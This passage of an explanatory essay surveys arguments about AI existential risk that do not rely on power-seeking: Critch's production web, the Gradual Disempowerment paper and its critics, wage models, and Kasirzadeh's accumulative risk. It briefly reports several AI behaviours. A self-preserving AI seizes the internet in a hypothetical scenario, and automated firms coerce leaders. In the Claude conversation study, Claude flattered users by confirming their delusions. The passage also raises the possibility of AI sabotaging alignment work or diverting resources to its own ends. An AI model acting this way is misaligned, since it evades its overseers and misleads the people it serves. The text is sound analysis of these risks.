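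Critch replied that no system will be perfectly aligned, and that competition could make a fairly well-aligned one less aligned. In his example, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may be an obstacle.

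An example with two companies shows the problem. The numbers measure how well the first company's board does, and the second company faces the same choice.

| | Second company keeps meetings | Second company drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **First company keeps meetings** | 3 | 1 |
| **First company drops them** | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by dropping the meetings, whatever the other does. So both drop them and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. An honest AI adviser could explain this to both boards, but it could not make either trust the other. Critch is right that aligning each system with its owner doesn't by itself solve coordination among the owners.

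Christiano answered that an AI is a standard example of misalignment if it keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants. Their disagreement was partly about what "misaligned" means. Critch was willing to say that the production web as a whole is misaligned, but that each part is aligned well enough for the people dealing with it to let it continue. He agreed with Rohin Shah's comment that the story depends on both poor alignment and poor coordination, and would stop being plausible if people greatly reduced either problem.

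Christiano's objection offers limited reassurance to someone who thinks alignment is hard. He argued that aligned AI would prevent the disaster, but she can't count on having aligned AI. For her, the production web remains a real possibility, even if AI has no convergent drive to seek power.

### How much companies gain by neglecting people

Christiano also argued that looking after people costs too little for competition to eliminate companies that do it. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of her income, while another saves 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the second investor's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, her share would fall by only about 31%.

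If the same gap applied in the earlier example, with automated companies growing by 20% a year and cautious ones by 19.2%, the automated companies' share would rise from 10% to only about 13% in 40 years.

Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny. He worried more about the early years, when a group that cares only about efficiency might pull ahead and others might copy it, with each step too small to alarm a regulator. He also thought companies would find it easier to agree on a simple goal, such as producing more, than on a complicated one, such as protecting human values.

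Christiano asked for an example showing why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate with each other better than their governments do, when a company that gave its best ideas to a foreign rival would lose business. Critch didn't give a concrete case and said he would try to clear up the confusion in another post. This is a serious gap in Critch's argument, because without such cooperation it is unclear why the companies' interests would prevail over those of their countries.

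Carl Shulman added that governments could step in. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China account for about two-fifths of the world's economy and an even larger share of AI and computing. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding extinction. If honest AI advisers told their leaders that unrestrained competition would kill everyone, including the leaders, the governments involved would be few enough to make a deal. A superpower also couldn't dismiss its own restraint as pointless, as one company among thousands might. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment between each AI system and its user would remove most of the risk, though he acknowledged that America and China might still knowingly take enormous risks.

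### What Critch believes about power-seeking AI

The production web doesn't rely on a convergent drive, but Critch doesn't doubt that AI could seek power. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell write that a system trained to please or engage its user has an incentive to stop the user from switching it off.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to the deaths of almost everyone. In one, robots come to dominate the economy and politics, and solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, so most people starve. In another, a social media AI picks up a desire to survive from imitating people and realises that people might switch it off. It acquires broader abilities to protect itself, then takes over the internet and many of the world's robots with the help of a second AI.

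The 2021 stories also include some power-seeking. In the fastest version, automated companies plant favourable news, fortify their factories and send armed drones to pressure national leaders. But Critch attributes the process as a whole to competition to produce more.

In a later post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch put the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligences and dies out at about 35%. He added another 50% for extinction through what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which people survive that first danger but gradually hand the economy over to machines. He explained in the comments that the two figures don't overlap, so if humanity avoids the first disaster, it still has about a 77% chance of dying out in the second. These are personal estimates, and he doesn't derive them from a model.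 In the 2021 discussion, he had put the chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%.

By 2024 Critch had also changed his explanation of why obedient AI would not be enough. He now expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept a future in which machines replace humanity, an attitude he calls successionism, and to gain power as the economy changes. Their AI systems could obey them perfectly and still help cause human extinction. If Critch is right, warnings from an aligned AI would not stop these owners, because they would already know the danger and accept it. In this account some people are willing to let the disaster happen, which is closer to wilful indifference than to diffusion of responsibility.

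Conversations with hundreds of colleagues led Critch to think that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. One reader replied that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder problem may be getting them to agree that it is coming. Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people, especially health care, so that they have money and a reason to lobby for human survival. He co-founded a health-care company partly for this purpose. When another reader asked how such industries could keep their influence if people had no economic, political or military power, Critch said that they couldn't, and that people would have to keep some of that power to survive.

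## Losing influence as AI replaces human work

The power that Critch thinks people must keep to survive depends partly on their being needed as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue that people could lose this power simply because AI does their work better and more cheaply. They also presented the argument at a machine-learning conference, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

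Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Nobody has to plan it, and AI systems don't have to coordinate or seek power. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with an abrupt takeover. They don't dispute that AI might have a convergent drive to seek power, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

### The argument in six claims

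Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned through explicit choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
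3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

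The fourth claim is a form of proxy failure. Most of the argument depends on the second, which is also the most original. Suppose a government doubles the price of bread. Voters can remove it at the next election, but dockers can also strike, officials can delay carrying out orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. People rarely have to do any of this, because ministers know they could. No large society has run without human labour, so it is hard to tell how much of what people credit to elections and markets comes from society's dependence on that labour.

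### The economy

By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. How people spend their wages guides what companies produce. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink as a share of income, and companies could earn more by selling to one another, as in Critch's production web.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies might replace workers faster than governments can adapt. Raising and educating a worker takes about two decades, while a company can copy an AI system almost at once. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession may stop training for it, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this to take decades. Slow replacement would give people more time to respond, but it would still reduce their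 leverage if it went far enough.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people direct the use of 90 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output grows to 1,000 units and people direct 100 of them, they are better off, but their share has dropped from 90% to 10%. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer get what they need, for instance because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. Someone who looked only at living standards would miss the relative stage, and by the time living standards fell, people might have little influence left.

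### How wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models part of this process. It treats all work as a collection of small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so more of one is of little use without more of the rest. A unit of capital, such as a machine, does an automated task exactly as well as a unit of labour, and in competitive markets each earns what it adds to output.

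In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital and one of labour, and neither amount changes. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, their formulas reduce to:

Output = [Φ⁵/10,000 + (1 − Φ)⁵]^(−1/4)

Wage = [(1 − Φ) × output]⁵

These hold until machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%. After that, output stays at 11 and the wage at 1. The table gives the results at several points.

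| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| **50%** | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| **80%** | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| **82%** | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| **85%** | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| **90%** | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| **100%** | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation helps workers. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and the scarcity of human labor limits output. Wages rise until shortly before they collapse, which happens once automation passes about 82% and there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do. Wages then fall by about 85% from their peak while output keeps rising.

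The timing depends on capital being fixed. If people save and build more machines, labour can stay scarce for longer and wages can keep rising. But Korinek and Suh find that once machines can do every task, wages collapse however much people save. If enough tasks are too complex for machines ever to master, wages can rise forever.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less gloomy about wages. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. AI then takes over part of every kind of "bottleneck" work, which is work essential to growth, such as producing energy or keeping order. People can still earn money because each hour they work saves the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, finds that average wages would be higher than before such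 AI existed.

But wages would stop rising with the economy. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can't exceed:

H / (Q + H)

H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work, and Q is the computing power of all machines. If Q equals H, labour gets at most half of all income. If Q grows to 99 times H, labour gets at most 1%, even though nobody's wage has fallen.

Going by his figures, this could be a long way off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all existing computers together perform 10²¹. Even on the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations per second as those computers. The comparison is crude, since replicating a person's work may take much less computing than a whole brain does.

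Labour's share of income can become very small in both models, though they differ on whether workers end up poorer. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that this share falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. These results don't show that people would lose influence, which depends on who owns the machines and whether ownership still brings control. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, a single household owns all the capital and does all the work, so full automation makes that household 11 times richer.

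### Culture

People have always created culture, passed it on and judged it, and this has limited what it could become. A belief that stopped its followers from working or having children tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit. If AI systems write most of what people read, keep them company and keep the economy running, a group with self-destructive beliefs no longer has to fall behind other groups.

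*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the paper, praises this point but doubts the conclusion. It argues that AI may dominate the supply of culture, but people who still have money will decide what sells. People will also see that those exploited by AI do badly, and will copy those who flourish.

Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He also denied that money protects anyone from bad ideas. He said people in India and Pakistan who earn very little run anonymous accounts that influence American political debate and even the opinions of some extremely rich people.

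Another reader compared AI writers to Voltaire, whom the French court read even though his ideas undermined it, because few writers on its own side were as witty. With capable AI, supporters of human control could produce equally engaging material, and people might well prefer it even if it made up only 1% of all the material funded. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would win the argument just by producing more text. It offers less reassurance about companies that compete for attention, since the most engaging material may not favour anyone's long-term interests.

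### The state

A government needs people to pay taxes and to staff its offices, police and army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gives even selfish rulers a reason to educate their citizens, keep them healthy and listen to them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do so. AI could replace officials and also soldiers, who might have refused to attack protesters. It could also give the state more influence over what people believe, making it harder for them to organise.

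States that live on oil revenue are the closest real comparison for the claim that people will lose influence as AI replaces their work. These governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens, and they are often less accountable to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still serve them. Norway's government still needs human officials and soldiers, though. A fully automated state would not, and since none exists, we can't observe how one would behave.

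### When a remedy shifts the burden

The obvious remedy for lost wages is redistribution, in which the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then spend as before, and companies still have to please them.

But this shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A worker who dislikes her employer's terms can withhold her labour, but someone who lives on government payments has nothing comparable to withhold, and the state depends less on her than it used to. AI companies that pay most of the taxes can also lobby to reduce government payments, and can fund media that present the cuts as fair. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, the state and culture could each make the others worse in this way.

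The critic asks why the systems shouldn't keep one another healthy instead, since they start out serving people reasonably well. Prosperous citizens can defend their right to vote and use their votes to protect their incomes. To avoid permanent dependence on payments, he also suggests that the state could give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without a new political decision each year.

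This would be safer than annual payments, but a government could still confiscate the capital or change the rules. Kulveit similarly argues that private wealth in general depends on the state to enforce property rights. The critic answers that this has always been true. A colleague of Kulveit's replies that the danger is greater when people can't work, because someone who loses her savings but still has a job can recover, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

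### What conversations with Claude reveal

Douglas and David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, later worked with two researchers at Anthropic to look for signs of disempowerment in real use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest.

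On one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The example given is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

| What goes wrong | In the example | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | The AI leads her to think that a forest with endangered species is poor scrubland | 0.048% |
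| **Value judgments** | She values the forest, but the AI pressures her into putting economic needs first | None found |
| **Actions** | She lets the AI write her public comment, which doesn't express her view | 0.018% |

A transcript usually can't show whether any of this happened, because it doesn't reveal what the user values or does later. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured potential, meaning conversations that could easily lead to such harm. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common kind, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The rates for the other two kinds were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 in the most common category.

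In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were stalking them or that they were prophets. It also wrote complete romantic messages that users sent and then regretted, with one commenting, "it wasn't me". Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

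The rates are rough estimates. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The true number of people harmed may be higher, because users who regret following advice often don't return to say so.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude may have changed, or more vulnerable people may have started using it and giving feedback. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to conversations overall. A company that trained its models only on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse, much as OpenAI did with flattery.

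### What individual and national figures leave out

The study measures something different from gradual disempowerment. A translator who lost her job to AI wouldn't appear in the data unless she talked to Claude about it. The study would also count someone as fully empowered if she saw her situation clearly and acted on her own values, even if she had no influence over her government. Sharma and colleagues recognise this difference and describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural.

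They suggest that before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If those teams regularly produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. The study shows that individuals sometimes hand over personal decisions in this way, but not that teams at work do so or that such teams outcompete others.

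Data on labour's share of income seem closer to the question. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put this share at 53.8% in the business sector outside farming for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, though this measure differs from the paper's 60% of GDP. The share had also been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies. Even a fall caused entirely by AI would show only that income was moving from workers to owners, not that voters or consumers had lost control of anything.

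### Whether people would keep their capital and their votes

The critic's main objection is that people don't need wages to hold economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since companies can always make more copies. Governments could also tax AI earnings. People wouldn't fall behind for lack of investing skill, because AI advisers could invest their money as well as AI systems invest their own.

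He concludes that wealth would become highly concentrated, but that some people would remain in charge. Likewise, in politics, most citizens might lose influence, but it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would lose theirs.

One reply is that investors can't easily hold a share of everything while technology is transforming the economy. Kulveit's colleague pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. But another reader noted that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, which suggests that the benefits would go to a few well-placed investors, as the critic predicts.

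Kulveit also argues that people can keep formal power while losing actual control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Similarly, AI systems might run a ministry on behalf of the institution while the minister approves whatever they propose. If the systems obeyed the president personally instead, the country would be moving toward dictatorship.

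A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. Later kings gave way peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. On this reading, the history is better evidence for a violent AI takeover than for a gradual loss of influence. The commenter is right about how the change began, so although the example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, it doesn't show that they would give up power without a threat.

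The critic's argument seems stronger for the people at the top than for everyone else. If it is correct, gradual disempowerment ends with a small elite in power. The critic accepts that this could happen without anyone trying to seize power, because elites could let markets and culture take their course.

### Whether aligned advisers would prevent it

The critic also raises Christiano and Shulman's objection to the production web. They argued that aligned AI would warn leaders in time, and that the number of leaders who had to agree would be small enough for them to make a deal.

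A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that leaders might understand the warning and carry on anyway. Someone might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years even if an AI then took over everything she owned. Each person who accepted this bargain would put pressure on others to do the same, because anyone who refused might lose her influence much sooner. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate could fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

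The critic raised more difficulties when he tried to make the best case for the view he was attacking. One country might have to inspect how developers had trained another's AI before trusting it to keep a promise, but the other country wouldn't let a foreign AI see its secrets. Companies might also stop offering honest advice on some subjects because it made them look bad, and customers might prefer AI that flattered them. The thumbs-up ratings for Claude give some support to the point about flattery. But those users were mostly seeking personal advice, and a head of state has much stronger reasons to want the truth.

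An adviser that serves one person faithfully can also harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated small worlds in which an AI assistant helped one person while a bystander was present. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to work out and pursue its user's goal, it reduced the bystander's power in 96% of the worlds, compared with 27% when it tried instead to increase its user's ability to achieve goals in general. These are toy environments, so the percentages are weak evidence about real societies. But the results illustrate why a society might not serve everyone even if millions of people had loyal assistants.

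A warning also helps only people who can act on it. Honest AI could tell citizens that their votes were losing influence, but it couldn't restore the bargaining power that had made governments respect those votes.

### Whether a permanent loss needs misaligned AI

The critic thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. He can imagine everyone losing power even if developers solve alignment, but guesses this is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

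Kulveit replied that this depends on the meaning of "aligned". If aligned AI does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen. If it does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that disempowerment would not happen. The critic still disagreed about the weaker meaning, so the dispute is only partly about words. They also disagree about whether competition between obedient systems could defeat the people those systems obey.

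Another co-author called misalignment "an extremely weak condition", since current systems aren't aligned. The same co-author complained that the critic had asked whether gradual disempowerment was as plausible as power-seeking AI, when it only had to be plausible enough to deserve attention. In their replies, neither co-author denied that power-seeking AI is dangerous. The paper says that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't sufficient, but it doesn't say that this is unnecessary.

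For someone who thinks alignment is hard but doubts that AI will seek power, the important case is AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't try to take over. The critic considers this the most distinctive version of the argument, but suspects that the situation wouldn't last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. If the systems were decent enough to help, they would solve the problem. If they were bad enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be power-seeking AI after all. He also allows that AI might do well on whatever people can check and make no effort on the rest, in which case it wouldn't hide its faults but wouldn't help anyone fix them either.

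He then describes a possible bad outcome in which about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people who use misaligned systems do better than those who don't. These users adopt beliefs that justify their choice and stop wanting AI that tells them what they are losing. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give the user a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the resources to their own ends. The critic found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

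This version comes close to assuming that AI will seek power, an assumption the paper does without. A system that diverts resources to its own ends is seeking power in a small way, even if it never plans a takeover. Without that assumption, the loss of influence has to come from the tasks that institutions give their AI. For example, a company might instruct its AI to reinvest all profits in growth. People outside the company would then control a shrinking share of the economy, even though the AI had only done its assigned task.

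The critic also thinks that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help, so most work on the problem can wait. Kulveit and colleagues think that people's ability to respond would weaken during the process. A general strike can stop an economy today, but it would achieve nothing once machines did all the work. Institutions could then ignore people even if no AI resisted reform, which gives Kulveit and colleagues a reason to think the loss of influence would be permanent. Part I of Christiano's story lacks such a reason. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss.

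But the process has to continue until people have almost no leverage left. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. A financial crisis, a war or a political revolt could stop automation partway. In Korinek and Suh's example, if automation stopped when machines could do 80% of tasks, workers would still receive 91% of income, and a strike would still halt the economy.

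## Small AI harms that add up to a collapse

A financial crisis or a war might cause the collapse of a society that AI had already weakened. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes this possibility in a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*. Her scenario ends with society breaking down, whereas gradual disempowerment can end with the economy running smoothly.

Researchers usually treat AI's threats to human survival as separate from its social harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In 2023, for example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his own worries from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that enough harms of the kind Gebru studies could together become an existential risk.

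### Decisive and accumulative risk

In Kasirzadeh's terms, decisive risk is the possibility of "abrupt large-scale events" that wipe out humanity or permanently reduce its potential. Accumulative risk comes from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

Her examples of decisive risk depend on instrumental convergence, because nothing else connects the machines' harmless goals to a disaster. One example is the paperclip maximiser. Another, which she attributes to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, is a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers that will help it prove a mathematical conjecture. In both cases, more computing power makes the machine better at gathering more resources.

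On the accumulative account, small harms could add up to a collapse even if no AI system ever acquired anything for itself. A fraudster might use AI to fake a politician's voice, and a company might use it to replace half its staff. Both act for ordinary human reasons, and the AI only does what they ask.

Kasirzadeh's account doesn't depend on a convergent drive, but she doesn't deny that one exists. She calls the paperclip maximiser's steps only "putatively" rational and cites a critical discussion of the theory, but doesn't argue against the theory herself. She wants research on superintelligence to continue, and presents her account as describing an additional path to catastrophe.

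### The scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the path with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch almost everyone, so people censor themselves and lose trust in institutions.

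Automation has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Plans for a basic income have failed, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. World trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them so deeply that nobody can restore order. Hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

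The table separates what has already happened from what the story assumes and what Kasirzadeh invented to illustrate it.

| Part of the story | Evidence | Assumption | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | People can already make convincing fake videos | Fakes will spread faster than ways of detecting them | Public debate has almost broken down by 2040 |
| **Insecurity** | A company showed that its drug-discovery software could suggest chemicals similar to the nerve agent VX | People with little expertise could make biological weapons | Hijacked household devices attack national power grids |
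| **Surveillance, lost trust and rights violations** | Someone hacked the phones of opposition politicians in Greece, and Poland used spyware against civil society | Most democracies will go the same way, and courts and voters won't stop them | Surveillance is almost worldwide by 2040 |
| **Economic instability** | Small trading errors have set off chains of automated trades | New jobs won't replace the lost ones, and governments won't make up for lost wages | The figures of 40% and 70% |
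| **Collapse** | Local faults grew into major blackouts in North America and Europe in 2003 | A long blackout would lead to war, and nobody could restore order | The attack on three continents |

The evidence covers each harm separately, and none of it shows the harms combining. It is weaker for some harms than for others. For instance, designing a poison on a computer is much easier than producing one. The cyberattack looks less far-fetched now that hundreds of AI agents have cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, though that attack damaged a single company and the one in this scenario would have to damage a whole continent.

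Kasirzadeh doesn't offer her figures as forecasts. She also doesn't say how much of each ingredient a collapse would need, so readers can't tell whether society would survive if automation had eliminated only 10% of jobs.

### How a disturbance spreads

Kasirzadeh bases the account on systems analysis, which studies how connected parts can produce results that no part would produce alone. She follows a disturbance through four stages. First, something small goes wrong, such as a trading error. The effects then spread to connected systems, as when other firms' programs react to the error. Next, the effects grow, either because one system builds on another's faulty output or because they feed back and worsen the original problem. For example, a government might increase surveillance, meet resistance from its citizens, and respond with more surveillance. Finally, the whole system reaches a threshold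 where one more small change transforms it.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a similar danger in food production. If farms came to rely on AI for irrigation, pest control and deliveries, one failure could spread quickly through all of them.

A simple power grid shows how a threshold works. Suppose ten stations share a demand of 100 units equally, so each normally supplies 10. When a station fails, the others share its load, and any station that exceeds its limit shuts down.

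| Limit of each station | Simultaneous failures that cause a total blackout |
|---|---|
| **15** | 4 |
| **13** | 3 |
| **12** | 2 |
| **11** | 1 |

With a limit of 12, for example, the grid survives one failure, because the other nine stations supply about 11.1 each. After two failures the remaining eight would have to supply 12.5 each, so they all shut down. Lowering the limits saves money, and customers notice nothing as long as every station works. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that accumulated AI harms use up society's spare capacity in the same way, until society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

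She contrasts this path with the decisive one in three respects.

| | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that each cause local problems |
| **Pattern of spread** | Quickly, into almost every part of society | Along particular links between sectors |
| **Development** | The crisis accelerates in one direction, and nothing holds it back | Harms interact and build up until a trigger causes a collapse |

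People can repair some of the damage along the accumulative path. In Kasirzadeh's chart of the two paths, the accumulative line zigzags to show local recoveries, though it rises overall. The chart is an illustration and isn't based on data.

### Whether the collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or ruining its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than earlier civilisations were. COVID-19, for example, spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

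This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would last. The world economy recovered from the pandemic, partly because the same connections let countries share research and vaccines. Engineers could also restart the ten power stations. Kasirzadeh's definition requires a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but she claims only that recovery in her scenario would be "extremely challenging" and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

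*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the step from a catastrophe to an existential outcome as a separate topic. Kasirzadeh's argument needs this step, and the wars at the end of her story might provide it. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill so many people that the survivors never rebuilt. But then the weapons would make the loss permanent, and AI would matter mainly because it had made their use more likely.

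People might also lose the skills they would need to recover. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models what happens to adaptive capacity, roughly the ability to cope with new situations, when AI replaces people's own exploration. If people still explore enough, capacity can settle at either a high level or zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a threshold. Capacity that starts below the threshold keeps falling, which could make a collapse last. But the threshold follows from the model's assumptions about how capacity grows. The model also holds the amount of exploration fixed, whereas a collapse that switched off the AI would force people to start exploring again.

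Recovery would be easier if some regions avoided the worst damage. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička points out that AI is developing at different speeds under different laws in the United States, China and the European Union. Regions that depended less on AI could help the others rebuild, unless trade or war spread the collapse to them too.

The hypothesis therefore plausibly explains how a severe global disaster could happen, but not a permanent one. Kasirzadeh allows for this conclusion, because she says her governance proposals also apply to a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms are catastrophic but not existential.

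### Whether the trigger makes the ending decisive

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and he could claim the 2040 story as an example. Nothing in the story is clearly irreversible until the grids fail, so the cyberattack looks like the decisive event.

One possible reply uses the power station example. When each station has a limit of 11, any single failure causes a blackout, so it hardly matters which station failed. The lack of spare capacity explains the blackout better than the individual fault does, because the same fault would have been harmless when the limit was 15. If a society were that fragile, preventing one cyberattack would still leave it exposed to the next shock.

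But this reply works only if the trigger is small. Kasirzadeh says "a modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, yet the trigger in her story is a coordinated attack that blacks out parts of three continents. That would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A routine software fault would have illustrated her hypothesis better.

She also doesn't say who carries out the attack. The networks of hijacked devices in her story are partly autonomous, so the attacker could be an AI system that seeks power. Years of smaller harms would make a society easier to take over, so the accumulative path could end in a traditional decisive event.

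### Whether people would let the harms build up

Jedlička objects that every feedback loop in Kasirzadeh's account makes things worse, as if people would watch their society decline without organising against it. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. He expects movements for and against AI to change its course before it develops as far as it does in Kasirzadeh's account.

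This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh mentions local recoveries and says that society's ability to correct itself weakens as harms accumulate. But in her story, resistance to surveillance only leads to more surveillance, and protests add to the chaos. No union, court or election solves any of the problems before 2040. Real institutions often do better, if slowly. For example, after researchers exposed the bias in the hospital algorithm, they worked with the manufacturer and found a way to remove most of it.

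Organised resistance might not prevent a collapse, though. Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could become violent, so it could either stop the harms from accumulating or trigger the collapse. He also accepts that some futures may end in the disempowerment that gradual scenarios describe, and he doesn't rule out an attempted AI takeover.

### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

Kasirzadeh also discusses the objection that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. She answers that her account's complexity is an advantage because the world is complex, and that better monitoring could identify dangerous thresholds and early warning signs.

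Even if Kasirzadeh's account is realistic, it may not be usable, and so far her reply is mostly a plan for research. She leaves the choice of thresholds to other work and admits that researchers are still uncertain how different feedback loops would interact. She recommends computer simulations, but these can only show what follows from the assumptions researchers put into them.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why the measurements would be difficult even in individual users. Slow changes produce no single event that attracts attention. Causes are also hard to separate, since a chatbot may make someone lonelier, or she may use it because she is already lonely. Averages can hide harm too. In one study, some teenagers who used social media felt better, some felt worse and some felt much the same.

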